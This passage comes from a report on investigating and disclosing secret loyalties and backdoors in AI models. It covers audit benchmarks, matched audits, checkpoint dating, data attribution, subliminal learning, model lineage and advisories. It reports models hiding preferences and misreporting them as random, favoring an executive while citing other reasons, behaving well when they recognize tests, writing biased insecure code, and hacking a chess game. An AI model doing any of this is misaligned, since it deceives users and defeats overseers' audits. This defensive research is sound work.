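*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the game thousands of times. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, covering 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator talked to each model, used one extra tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. The rates below are averages over all 14 behaviors.

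| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering the model's activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat plus many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many raw-text continuations | 58.0% |

The best tools were black-box ones that automatically tried many varied prompts. One model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. Having this model write user messages was particularly good at exposing the behavior, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated them. The investigator found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. No tool that read the model's internal activity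 helped.

Access to the models' internal activity helped the investigator little overall. It raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on those that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained hardest not to confess. Part of the problem was that the investigator used its tools poorly. In one case, a sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, which pointed to the hidden behavior of faking solutions to impossible coding tests, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed it.

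These rates may well understate what auditors can do now, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the target models may be easier to audit than a real attacker's. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that results from planted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. That matters less after a suspected attack, since an attacker's behavior would also be planted.

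### What training data can reveal

Lamerton and Roger got more encouraging results by examining the training data instead of the model. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, without telling it about the loyalty. When 12.5% of the training data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. The count was three of five when 6.25% was poisoned, and one of three at 3.125%.

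Those numbers are tiny, and probably fewer than half of the poisoned conversations in each sample got the top rating. But investigators don't need to find them all, because a single one can give them the politician's name, which was the most useful thing for an auditor to know.

A narrow loyalty may also need more poison than a simple backdoor. Under the same training setup, a backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took the whole training set to work about 70% of the time. More poison gives data monitors more to find, but these poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, and a careful attacker would use subtler ones. Phantom Transfer shows that subtler poison can work, since an AI judge couldn't pick out the attack's examples.

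Forethought recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data, partly so that auditors can consult it later. Without one, an attacker could add poisoned data that never appears in the files investigators search.

### Running a matched audit

Only a limited number of people and organizations are plausible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, which gives an investigator one advantage over someone looking for an arbitrary trigger. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority beneficiaries, mainly senior officials in adversarial states, officials in the US and allied countries, and leaders of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

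Evidence from the incident can shorten the list of possible beneficiaries, but an employee who tampered with a model may have done it for someone else. Banerjee and Aarne include recruitment by a foreign government among insiders' possible motives. The list should also include the developer's own executives, so someone who doesn't report to them should write it.

For each beneficiary, the auditors write realistic scenarios in which the model could favor it, such as choosing a contractor, summarizing a scandal or reviewing a government agency's code. They then write a second version of each scenario that changes only the beneficiary, replacing it with one as similar as possible, for example another company of the same size in the same industry. Several replacements are better than one, because the model may have ordinary reasons to prefer a particular name.

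Next, the auditors run both versions on the suspect model and on a clean one. They need the clean model as a baseline because models favor certain people even when nobody has implanted a loyalty. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested leading models on business decisions that affected a chief executive's pay. Across four of them, the executive's financial stake shifted the results by 9.7 percentage points. In one trial, the model's reasoning included the effect on the executive's bonus, but the model justified its recommendation by citing the project's risks and near-term returns.

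The best clean model for comparison is a checkpoint from before the earliest plausible tampering. Later legitimate training may also have changed the model's preferences, so a difference between the checkpoint and the suspect model is worth investigating but doesn't prove an attack. If no clean checkpoint exists, auditors can use other developers' models. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading company, so their models probably don't share the same secret loyalty. But those models also differ in many harmless ways, which makes the comparison much less precise.

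Lamerton and Roger consider it too expensive to test every combination of beneficiary and activating condition. With 25 beneficiaries, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit takes 20,000 conversations, or 40,000 if a clean model is tested as well. A large developer can afford that. With 2,000 beneficiaries, the total including the clean model rises to 3.2 million, and the developer would need to prioritize some combinations. A bigger obstacle than cost is that nobody can list every condition an attacker might choose.

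### A worked comparison

Suppose the auditors suspect that a model favors company A. They write 500 scenarios in which the model must choose between two bidders for a contract. Each scenario has two versions, one in which company A bids against a rival and one in which a similar company B bids against the same rival. The table gives invented results.

| | Chose A over the rival | Chose B over the rival | Difference |
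|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 290 of 500 (58%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 8 points |
| Clean model | 265 of 500 (53%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 3 points |

The clean model also prefers A slightly, so the auditors subtract its preference. The unexplained difference is

$$D = (58 - 50) - (53 - 50) = 5 \text{ points}$$

To judge whether chance could explain it, they calculate the standard error, which measures how much $D$ would typically vary if they repeated the test with new scenarios. If $p$ is each of the four proportions and $n$ is the number of scenarios,

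$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum \frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The difference is barely larger than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. If the auditors got the same percentages with 5,000 scenarios, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, which would be hard to put down to luck. (The formula treats the four results as independent. Matched scenarios tend to vary together, so the true error is probably smaller.)

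Testing many beneficiaries produces false leads. If the auditors investigate anyone the model favors by more than two standard errors, they will get about 45 suspects out of 2,000 by chance alone. They should retest the strongest leads on new scenarios.

A narrow loyalty can also barely change the average. If the suspect model behaved exactly like the clean one except that it always chose A in 1% of scenarios, its overall rate of choosing A would rise by only half a percentage point. The auditors should therefore run each scenario several times and read the scenarios where the two models differ most.

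### Looking inside the model

Auditors with access to the weights can also compare the models' internal activity on the same matched prompts. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests looking for signs that a model gives one person or organization special influence over its actions. These signs may be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge, since any model trained on a lot of text about a president will represent that president in detail. A narrow loyalty may also leave a smaller trace than a broad one.

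*LoyalLens*, a small open-source project, offers early evidence. Its developers trained pairs of small models on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens of answers, which favored the principal for one model and were neutral for the other. A simple classifier perfectly distinguished the two models by their internal activity, even on prompts that didn't mention the principal. But the classifier didn't work for other principals, and it needed a control model with nearly identical training, which responders rarely have.

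The project also measured whether a model's preference grew when the principal had more to gain. It didn't, which suggests the models had learned to favor the principal but not to base their actions on its interests. Auditors can run the same check by varying the stakes in their scenarios.

A model's internal activity may be more useful for choosing what to test next than as evidence. *Value Probes* (2026) describes an auditing agent that was substantially more successful when it used the target model's internal activity to estimate which conversations were worth continuing.

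### Models that recognize tests

A loyal model may behave well during an audit because it recognizes the audit. In the Qwen experiment, Lamerton and Roger told Petri at level 3 that the loyalty would activate only if, among other conditions, there was evidence that the scenario was real and not a researcher's test. A contrived conversation might therefore have failed to activate the loyalty even if it met the other conditions.

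Auditors can make their scenarios more convincing by adapting real conversations and changing only the names. For a hosted model, they can also search stored conversations for favoritism toward the people on their list, because the model wasn't being tested during those conversations. As with scanners, they should keep some tests private.

If the auditors can see the model's reasoning, they should count how often it mentions a possible test and analyze those conversations separately. If the suspect model raises the possibility far more often than the clean one, the auditors should investigate further. The reasoning is also a better guide to motives than the final answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' own preferences influenced their choices, and that the models almost never disclosed this in their answers. Some models acknowledged the preference in their reasoning and then told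 the user that the choice was random.

Auditors can also alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it, but interventions like this can mislead them. In AuditBench, steering models toward honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. If a model can recognize every test the auditors can devise, no behavioral audit will reveal its loyalty.

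### What a developer can say after a clean audit

After a clean audit, the developer can say which beneficiaries it tested for, in what situations, with what access, and how large a bias it would have detected. With 5,000 scenarios per beneficiary, as in the worked comparison, a result near zero rules out an average bias of more than about three points in situations like those tested. The result provides almost no evidence about beneficiaries the developer didn't test for.

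An audit that finds nothing can still miss rare behavior. If 150 tests detect nothing, the true rate could still be about 2%, or 20,000 cases in a million similar conversations.

The developer should also report how many deliberately planted loyalties the same auditors found in test copies of the model. A clean result is a real reason for confidence if the auditors found nine out of ten, but it means little if they found only two. Either way, the developer can say that it looked for particular loyalties and didn't find them, but not that the model has none.

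## Tracing the cause and the affected descendants

Once investigators can reproduce a hidden behavior, or suspect one strongly enough to act, they need to find out how it got into the model. They also need to find the other models, code and decisions it may have affected.

### Dating a behavior by testing checkpoints

If investigators know how to trigger a behavior, they can use saved checkpoints to quickly find when it first appeared. Suppose a training run saved 1,024 checkpoints and the last one has a backdoor. The investigators test number 512. If the backdoor is missing, it appeared later, so they test number 768, halfway through the rest. Each test halves the candidates, so they need $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ tests. If the backdoor first appeared in checkpoint 613, they would test 512, 768, 640, 576, 608, 624, 616, 612, 614 and 613.

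This works only if the behavior persists once it appears, and in real training it may not. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a model on data from a backdoored model that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The new model picked up the backdoor, answering in French on 17.0% of such prompts at one checkpoint but on only 8.5% two checkpoints later, when training ended. An investigator who ignored rates below 10% would have found the backdoor in the earlier checkpoint and missed it in the final model.

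The behavior can also appear long after the tampering starts. That model first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples, all of them from the backdoored teacher. The search therefore gives only the latest date the tampering could have begun, and the checkpoint just before that date may already have been trained on a lot of poisoned data.

Weak backdoors make individual tests unreliable. If a backdoor works 8.5% of the time, a test with ten prompts will miss it 41% of the time, and a test with 50 prompts about 1%. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, and no later test corrects it. If each of the ten tests is right 95% of the time, the whole search is right only 60% of the time. Testing every 64th checkpoint first helps because it shows, in 16 tests, whether the behavior grew gradually or came and went. Investigators can also measure the probability the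 model assigns to the bad answer, which may rise before the model first gives that answer.

Investigators can't test checkpoints for a triggered behavior if nobody knows the trigger. They could in principle date a secret loyalty that has no trigger, but a matched audit of 5,000 scenarios, each in two versions, takes 10,000 conversations per checkpoint, or 100,000 for ten checkpoints. Early checkpoints may also lack the skill that the behavior requires. For example, testing can't reveal that a model has learned to sabotage code if the model can't yet write working code.

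### Finding the source

Even a precise date leaves a lot of data to search. In a run on 15 trillion tokens with 1,024 evenly spaced checkpoints, about 15 billion tokens separate one checkpoint from the next.

Training-data attribution estimates which examples taught the model a behavior. When a model trains on an example $z$, its weights shift slightly to make $z$ more likely. Investigators can estimate whether the same shift also made the bad answer $b$ more likely:

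$$\text{influence}(z, b) \approx \eta \, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(b)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on an example, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (how that error changes with each weight), and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A large positive result means learning $z$ also taught the model $b$. Investigators repeat the calculation at several checkpoints and rank the examples.

Scoring trillions of tokens of training data takes a lot of compute, and if the poison is spread thinly over many examples, no single example may score high. Banerjee and Aarne list as an open problem whether defenders who know the bad behavior can reliably find the examples that caused it, though they consider this easier than finding poison without knowing what it does.

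Investigators can sometimes identify a bad dataset without identifying any bad example. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied datasets that pass on a bias even after the attacker has removed every explicit mention of it. They converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean answers to the same prompts, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Then they searched a large vocabulary for the 20 words or names closest to that average.

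When an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the dataset supplied the clean answers, those 20 included something related to the planted topic for 97% of datasets and matched a given wrong topic 7% of the time. When other models supplied the clean answers, the rates were 57% and 11%. The method often finds only the general subject, such as religion instead of Catholicism. It would probably do worse on a partly poisoned dataset, since every example in the datasets tested came from the attacker's model.

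That gap is a good reason to record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. They also want developers to keep source addresses and dates for web text, and to log every filter or edit applied to a dataset. Ideally a developer would also save the weights, data batch and random seed at every training step, but that would take an enormous amount of storage.

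| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | The latest date by which the tampering had begun | What caused the behavior |
| Data attribution | Which examples probably taught it | Who wrote them, and why |
| Dataset version records | When an example entered the data, from where, and what changed it | Whether someone added data outside the recorded process |
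| Access and approval logs | Which account changed or approved something | Whether the account's owner did it |

The records are most useful in combination. Investigators have a strong lead if, for example, the behavior appears in checkpoint 613, the highest-ranked examples all come from one file, and one account added that file without the usual review. If the records show nothing, the cause may be something nobody thought to record, like the trading program through which attackers got into 3CX.

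### Deliberate or accidental

Investigators may find behavior that looks like a backdoor but that nobody planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible example. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another model judged how secure the code was.

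In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such details. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't explain the results.

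The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a test of 121 combinations would probably produce one or two gaps that large by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, because CrowdStrike found significant increases for several groups and places that are politically sensitive in China, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

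CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training for this may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, which may then have affected its code. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behavior elsewhere.

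The code also fits an accident better than sabotage. Some of it wasn't valid PHP, so it would have been useless to a saboteur. Openly refusing nearly half the requests for one group is also a poor way to hide an attack.

Uren (2025) discussed R1 alongside xAI's Grok in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, Musk's company, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The effect resembles that of a secret loyalty, but the behavior would count as one only if it were deliberate.

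Investigators could test xAI's explanation by telling the model that a different company made it. If it then looked up that company's leader, the explanation would probably be right. If it kept looking up Musk, they would have more reason to search the training data for examples that favored him.

A similar experiment would help with R1. Someone could train a small clean model on political material alone and see whether its code became less secure for the same groups. If it did, investigators would not need to assume that R1's training data contained malicious code.

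Training data can also contain signs that the behavior was deliberate. Lamerton and Roger kept their model's secret loyalty narrow by including examples in which it refused to act for other politicians. Matched examples that teach a model both when to misbehave and when not to are unlikely to arise by accident. Records of who added the data, what reason they gave and whether they avoided review are also useful. But a careful attacker would try to make sabotage look like a side effect of ordinary training, so investigators may never determine whether it was deliberate.

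The developer can contain the model before it knows whether someone planted the behavior deliberately. Insecure code from the model exposes users to attack whatever the cause, and restoring a suspended service is easier than undoing a breach. Intent matters more for the investigation, because someone who planted one behavior may have planted others and may still have access. Until the developer knows, it should assume both are possible and limit access.

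### How a behavior reaches other models

A fine-tuned model starts from the compromised weights, so it may keep the behavior, and further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove it. Compression may weaken or preserve it. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by a simple average such as

$$W = \alpha W_1 + (1 - \alpha) W_2$$

If only $W_1$ has a backdoor, a small $\alpha$ dilutes it, but only a test can show whether it still works.

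A model can also inherit behavior through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. DeepSeek trained existing models on R1's responses and released them as smaller versions of R1. CrowdStrike tested one based on Llama and found much the same biases in its code, often in a more extreme form. R1's responses may have expressed those biases openly, so the student could have learned them by ordinary imitation.

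### Subliminal learning

Filtering a teacher model's outputs may not keep its traits from passing to a student model. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the setup in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the researchers told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. After training, the student named the teacher's favorite animal as its own more often than before.

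Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student shared a base model. For instance, it worked from one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to another, but not from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5. A simplified calculation explains why a shared base matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on the training data change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how each output responds to each weight. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, take the dot product of the two changes:

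$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta \lVert J \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

More recent experiments show that traits more harmful than a fondness for owls can pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński and colleagues' French backdoor passed to students through number sequences that contained neither names nor French. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next number answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on 0% of other prompts. The weaker student described earlier was trained only on the numbers themselves and needed 50 times as much data. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at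 chess by hacking the game. Its students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

A different base model makes transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a preference for an animal sometimes transferred through numbers between small models with different starting weights, data, sizes and even architectures. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student preferred the animal more than every control student did in 97% of runs, and the typical gain over its matched control was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the student exceeded every control in only 19% of runs and the typical gain was less than one point, though the largest was 61 points.

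Tests on larger models have rarely found such transfer through number sequences or unrelated answers, although Tang and colleagues cite a few modest cases from earlier work. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, and Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of a letter-counting skill from Qwen to Nemotron. However, Jürß and Liò note that the Phantom Transfer attack used ordinary text to carry biases between model families such as Gemma and GPT, even after the attackers filtered out every specific mention.

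Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In one of their tests, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without that prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did observe it with all the weights trained, but in a very small model. Responders should therefore test a student with the system prompt from its training, because a test without it could easily miss an inherited trait.

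The effect may also appear in unexpected places. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new training tasks tested, though not for every animal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained a model on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator, which drew more cats. A list of descendants should therefore include systems that use an affected model as a component. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues could also identify nearly every student's trait from the change in its weights, which may help responders who have both the student and its base.

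### Lineage records

Developers have to find a model's descendants before they can test them. *Spanner* (2026) counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on November 23, 2026, including 441,895 labeled as text generators. A model's page can name the base model it came from, but *modelDNA* (2026) notes that this field is optional, unverified and often empty. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models from the site: those with at least one "like" in August 2025 and the models they came from. They could link only 39,942 of these (26%) to a training dataset, even counting datasets named only on an ancestor's page.

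An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and license. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to create one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates how complete the files were because 20 of those points were for basic fields, such as a version number, that every file had. Only 38,542 of the models (39%) listed any datasets, and the section describing the model's training, testing and limitations was about 20% complete.

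A complete bill could still be wrong, since it contains only what the publisher disclosed. Investigators can check some claims against the weights. *modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with 7 billion parameters and compares them with samples from possible parents. It can also estimate the proportions in a merge by finding the mixture of parents that best matches the sample. If all 441,895 text generators were that size, sampling them would require reading 44 to 133 terabytes, which a large developer could manage.

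When the weights aren't available, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes using the probabilities that a model assigns to chosen text. Fine-tuning makes text like the training data more probable, and comparing these increases across models can suggest which models were derived from which.

These methods can find descendants that nobody declared, but a wrong match could lead investigators to accuse an innocent publisher. Comparing weights will probably miss a student model that started from unrelated weights, because it inherited only the suspect model's behavior. To identify such students, investigators depend on the publisher's records or on the suspect model's owner finding large collections of the model's outputs.

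### A worked family tree

Suppose someone poisoned the training of a model called M. Logs show that the attacker first got access after checkpoint 400, and the trigger works from checkpoint 613 on. The developer can label each model by what it knows:

- Affected means that the trigger works, or that the file is an exact copy of one where it does.
- Suspect means that the behavior could have reached the model and nobody has ruled it out.
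- Clear means that reliable records show no route by which it could have arrived.

```
Checkpoint 400, before the attacker had access      CLEAR
├── P: fine-tuned from checkpoint 400               CLEAR
├── S: checkpoint 400 trained on M's outputs        SUSPECT
└── Checkpoint 500, trigger doesn't work            SUSPECT
    └── Checkpoint 613, trigger works               AFFECTED
        └── M: the released model                   AFFECTED
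            ├── M-small: compressed, trigger fails  SUSPECT
            ├── M-law: fine-tuned, trigger works    AFFECTED
            │   └── M-mix: merged with model Q      SUSPECT
            ├── R: other base, M's outputs          SUSPECT
            └── N: successor, M wrote its code      SUSPECT
```

M-small remains suspect even though the trigger fails on it, because a different trigger might work or the attacker may have planted more than one behavior. S started from a clean checkpoint, but it was trained on M's outputs and shares a base with M, so the developer should test S before R. P is clear only if its fine-tuning data didn't come from M.

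The labels can change. If investigators find that the attacker got in earlier than they thought, as happened at SolarWinds, checkpoint 400 and P become suspect too. The developer should record the reason for each label so that it knows which ones to revise.

### Successors and past work

Even if model N in the tree has no weights or training text from M, M could have influenced it by writing training code, filtering data or grading answers. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successor through synthetic data. The developer should list everything M did for N and begin with the filters and graders, because one biased grader can influence millions of training examples. An unrelated model can repeat a sample of that work, and people can examine the cases where the results differ.

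Investigators also need to review the work M did for customers. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that inserts vulnerabilities for nine months before anyone notices, after which companies and governments rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell which code is safe. Most incidents probably won't require that. If investigators know the trigger, they can search saved prompts for it and first review the work M produced from those prompts. If they don't, they can start with the code that would do the most damage if it were flawed, such as code that handles logins, payments or encryption.

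Suppose M wrote a million code changes and 3% of them affect security. Automatic tools and an unrelated model could screen every change. If people also spent 15 minutes on each of the 30,000 security changes, the work would take 7,500 hours, or a month for a team of 50. Reviewers usually can't tell whether M inserted a flaw deliberately or by mistake, but they should fix it either way.

Decisions are harder to review because they often have no single right answer. If M helped choose job applicants or contractors, its users could run the saved inputs through an unrelated model and have people reconsider the cases where the outcome changes. If nobody saved the inputs, the users may have to redo the most important decisions from scratch.

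## Whom to tell, what to tell them and when

Once a developer has sorted related models into affected, suspect and clear, it has to tell the people who run them. Software companies have a well-tested way of doing this, but it relies on a patch being on its way, and a patch for model weights may be months away.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, someone reports a vulnerability privately before an agreed publication date. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces this process to two questions, what to do with the information and who else to tell. The people involved keep asking both until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

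CERT/CC distinguishes five roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter tells the vendor, which made or maintains the product. Deployers install the fix or take other action, and a coordinator helps the others work together. One organization can have several roles. For example, a developer that finds a backdoor in its own open-weight model is both finder and vendor, and everyone running a copy is a deployer.

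An embargo is the agreed period of silence, and CERT/CC's default is 45 days. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor, which the reporter may extend if the vendor is cooperative and has a good reason for the delay. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive if it has ignored messages for at least two weeks and the agreed date has passed. If nobody set a date, the vendor counts as unresponsive six weeks after its last reply. The reporter can then publish alone or bring in a coordinator.

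If there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the embargo ends immediately. The parties then publish whatever advice they have, even without a fix, because deployers can adjust if they at least know the vendor is working on the problem.

The vendor's public notice is called an advisory. ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, and its US edition is ANSI's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019). The standard's goals include fixing flaws, limiting harm from disclosure itself, and giving users enough information to judge their own risk. After a weights compromise, the developer may be able to help users judge their risk long before it can fix anything.

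### Why an embargo protects less against an implant

An embargo on an ordinary software flaw relies on the hope that no attacker has found it yet. When the flaw is an implanted behavior, at least one attacker knew about it before the developer did. The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what happens on other people's computers, so having no evidence of exploitation is a poor reason to stay silent.

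The vendor is also supposed to use the embargo to prepare a fix. If retraining takes four months, a 45-day embargo ends about 11 weeks too early. But users may not need to wait for a repaired model, because they can switch to another one. CERT/CC recalls that its 2004 advice to use a different browser was controversial, and notes that telling people to use a different car or bank would be much harder. Switching models is easy for someone who uses a chatbot but much harder for a company that has fine-tuned its model.

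Secrecy is even harder to maintain when other models have been derived from the affected one. CERT/CC advises shorter embargoes when many people may be using affected products from unknown vendors, because publication is one of the main ways to find those vendors. Telling more people privately also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the news, the overall chance is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred.

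Sometimes there is no obvious vendor to notify. CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, and had no way to tell which products contained such classifiers. A developer that finds poisoned data in a public dataset would have a similar problem, because anyone may have trained on it.

### Publishing the trigger

If a developer publishes a backdoor's trigger, users can search their logs for it, test models derived from the compromised one and block prompts that contain it. But attackers can also use the trigger against any copy still running. The danger of publishing it depends partly on what the backdoor does. Many attackers could exploit a backdoor that makes a coding agent run commands, while one that makes a model recommend a particular company's products mostly helps that company.

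The developer of a hosted model can avoid most of this problem. It can withdraw the model, search its own logs for the trigger, warn the customers whose conversations contained it, and publish the trigger afterwards.

The developer of an open-weight model could publish some details and restrict others. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) did this with the model failures it studied. The public version contained cleaned-up prompts and scoring rules, while affected companies and peer reviewers could get the full transcripts in confidence. They could also get a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the restricted files, so auditors could later confirm that everyone had received the same data. After a weights incident, the developer could give the trigger only to large hosting services, a coordinator and the owners of known descendants, and publish everything else.

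Another option is to publish only a hash of the trigger. Users could then hash phrases from their logs and look for a match. A hash does little to protect a short trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows $50{,}000^3$, or about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$, three-word phrases, and a graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes per second could try them all in about three and a half hours. A trigger of five random words would be safe from this kind of guessing. But with a trigger of any length, users would find only the exact phrase, which may not be the one an attacker uses.

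Withholding the trigger may not keep it secret for long. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can reconstruct some triggers from a model's files alone, so once an advisory names an affected open-weight model, attackers know which files to scan. The developer should therefore set a date for releasing the trigger, soon after the main hosts have removed or filtered the model. Small companies that weren't told the trigger privately will need it to check their past work.

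### Early warning or delay

The main argument for an early public warning is that it reaches people the developer doesn't know about. Suppose 1,000 companies run a compromised open-weight model and the developer can contact 600 of them. If it warns only those 600 and they all stop using the model after five days, the other 400 remain exposed for the whole 60-day embargo. The total exposure for all 1,000 is 27,000 company-days. If a public warning instead got 800 companies to stop after five days and the other 200 kept running the model, the total over the same 60 days would be 16,000.

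These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. A public warning may also attract new attackers. In this example, delay would be better only if publicity made each day of exposure more than about 1.7 times as dangerous. That is quite plausible if the warning includes a trigger that anyone can use, and less likely if it doesn't.

False alarms are another reason to wait. Most alarms from routine scans may be false, and people would soon ignore warnings from a developer that announced every one. But the developer can warn hosting partners privately, say how confident it is, and go public when investigators reproduce the behavior. A warning can also start too broad and be narrowed later, as CISA's order on Orion was.

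Investigators may also want to keep the incident secret so that a suspected insider doesn't destroy evidence. This can justify a few days' delay while they copy the records and cut off the suspect's access, but the case for secrecy is much weaker after that. During the delay, the developer can suspend downloads without explaining why. Someone outside the investigation should approve any extension, because investigators can nearly always find a reason to wait another week.

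Once a developer has confirmed a backdoor in a released model, the argument for warning users early is stronger than the argument for waiting, because the attacker already knows about the backdoor, a fix may be far away and users can do something to protect themselves. The times in the table are suggestions.

| What the developer knows | Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model may be compromised | Staff who use it, and the supplier of any suspect data | Before anyone uses the model or data again |
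| A released model is suspect, but nobody has reproduced the behavior | Hosting partners, customers with the most to lose, a coordinator | Within two days, with a date for the next update |
| Investigators have reproduced a backdoor in a released model | All users, owners of known descendants, the public | Within a few days, usually without the trigger |
| Attackers are using the backdoor, or the trigger has leaked | Everyone, with all the details that help them protect themselves | Immediately |

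If the poisoned data came from a public dataset, the developer should also warn other companies that may have trained on it, even if the developer's own model never left its systems. The developer can send them the dataset's name and version before it understands what the poisoned data does.

### What the advisory should contain

The ISO standard lists the elements of an advisory, including the affected products, a description, the impact, the remedy and a revision history. An advisory about weights also needs the exact files, the strength of the evidence and the tests nobody has done. The invented example below is for model M from the family tree in the previous section.

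| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected | M, version 1.2, with a SHA-256 hash beginning 9b41c7e2; M-law, all versions |
| Unknown | M-small, M-mix, R, and any other model derived from M |
| Behavior | Writes login code that accepts a wrong password |
| Conditions | A particular phrase in the prompt; we will publish it on March 20 |
| Confidence | High: the flaw appeared in 94 of 100 tests with the phrase and none of 100 without it |
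| Known attacks | None found in our hosted logs since January 5; we have no records from downloaded copies |
| What to do now | Stop using M to write code, remove its access to passwords and live systems, keep your logs, and review login code it has written |
| Not checked | Other triggers, compressed versions, prompts in languages other than English |
| Next update | March 13, or sooner if we learn of an attack |

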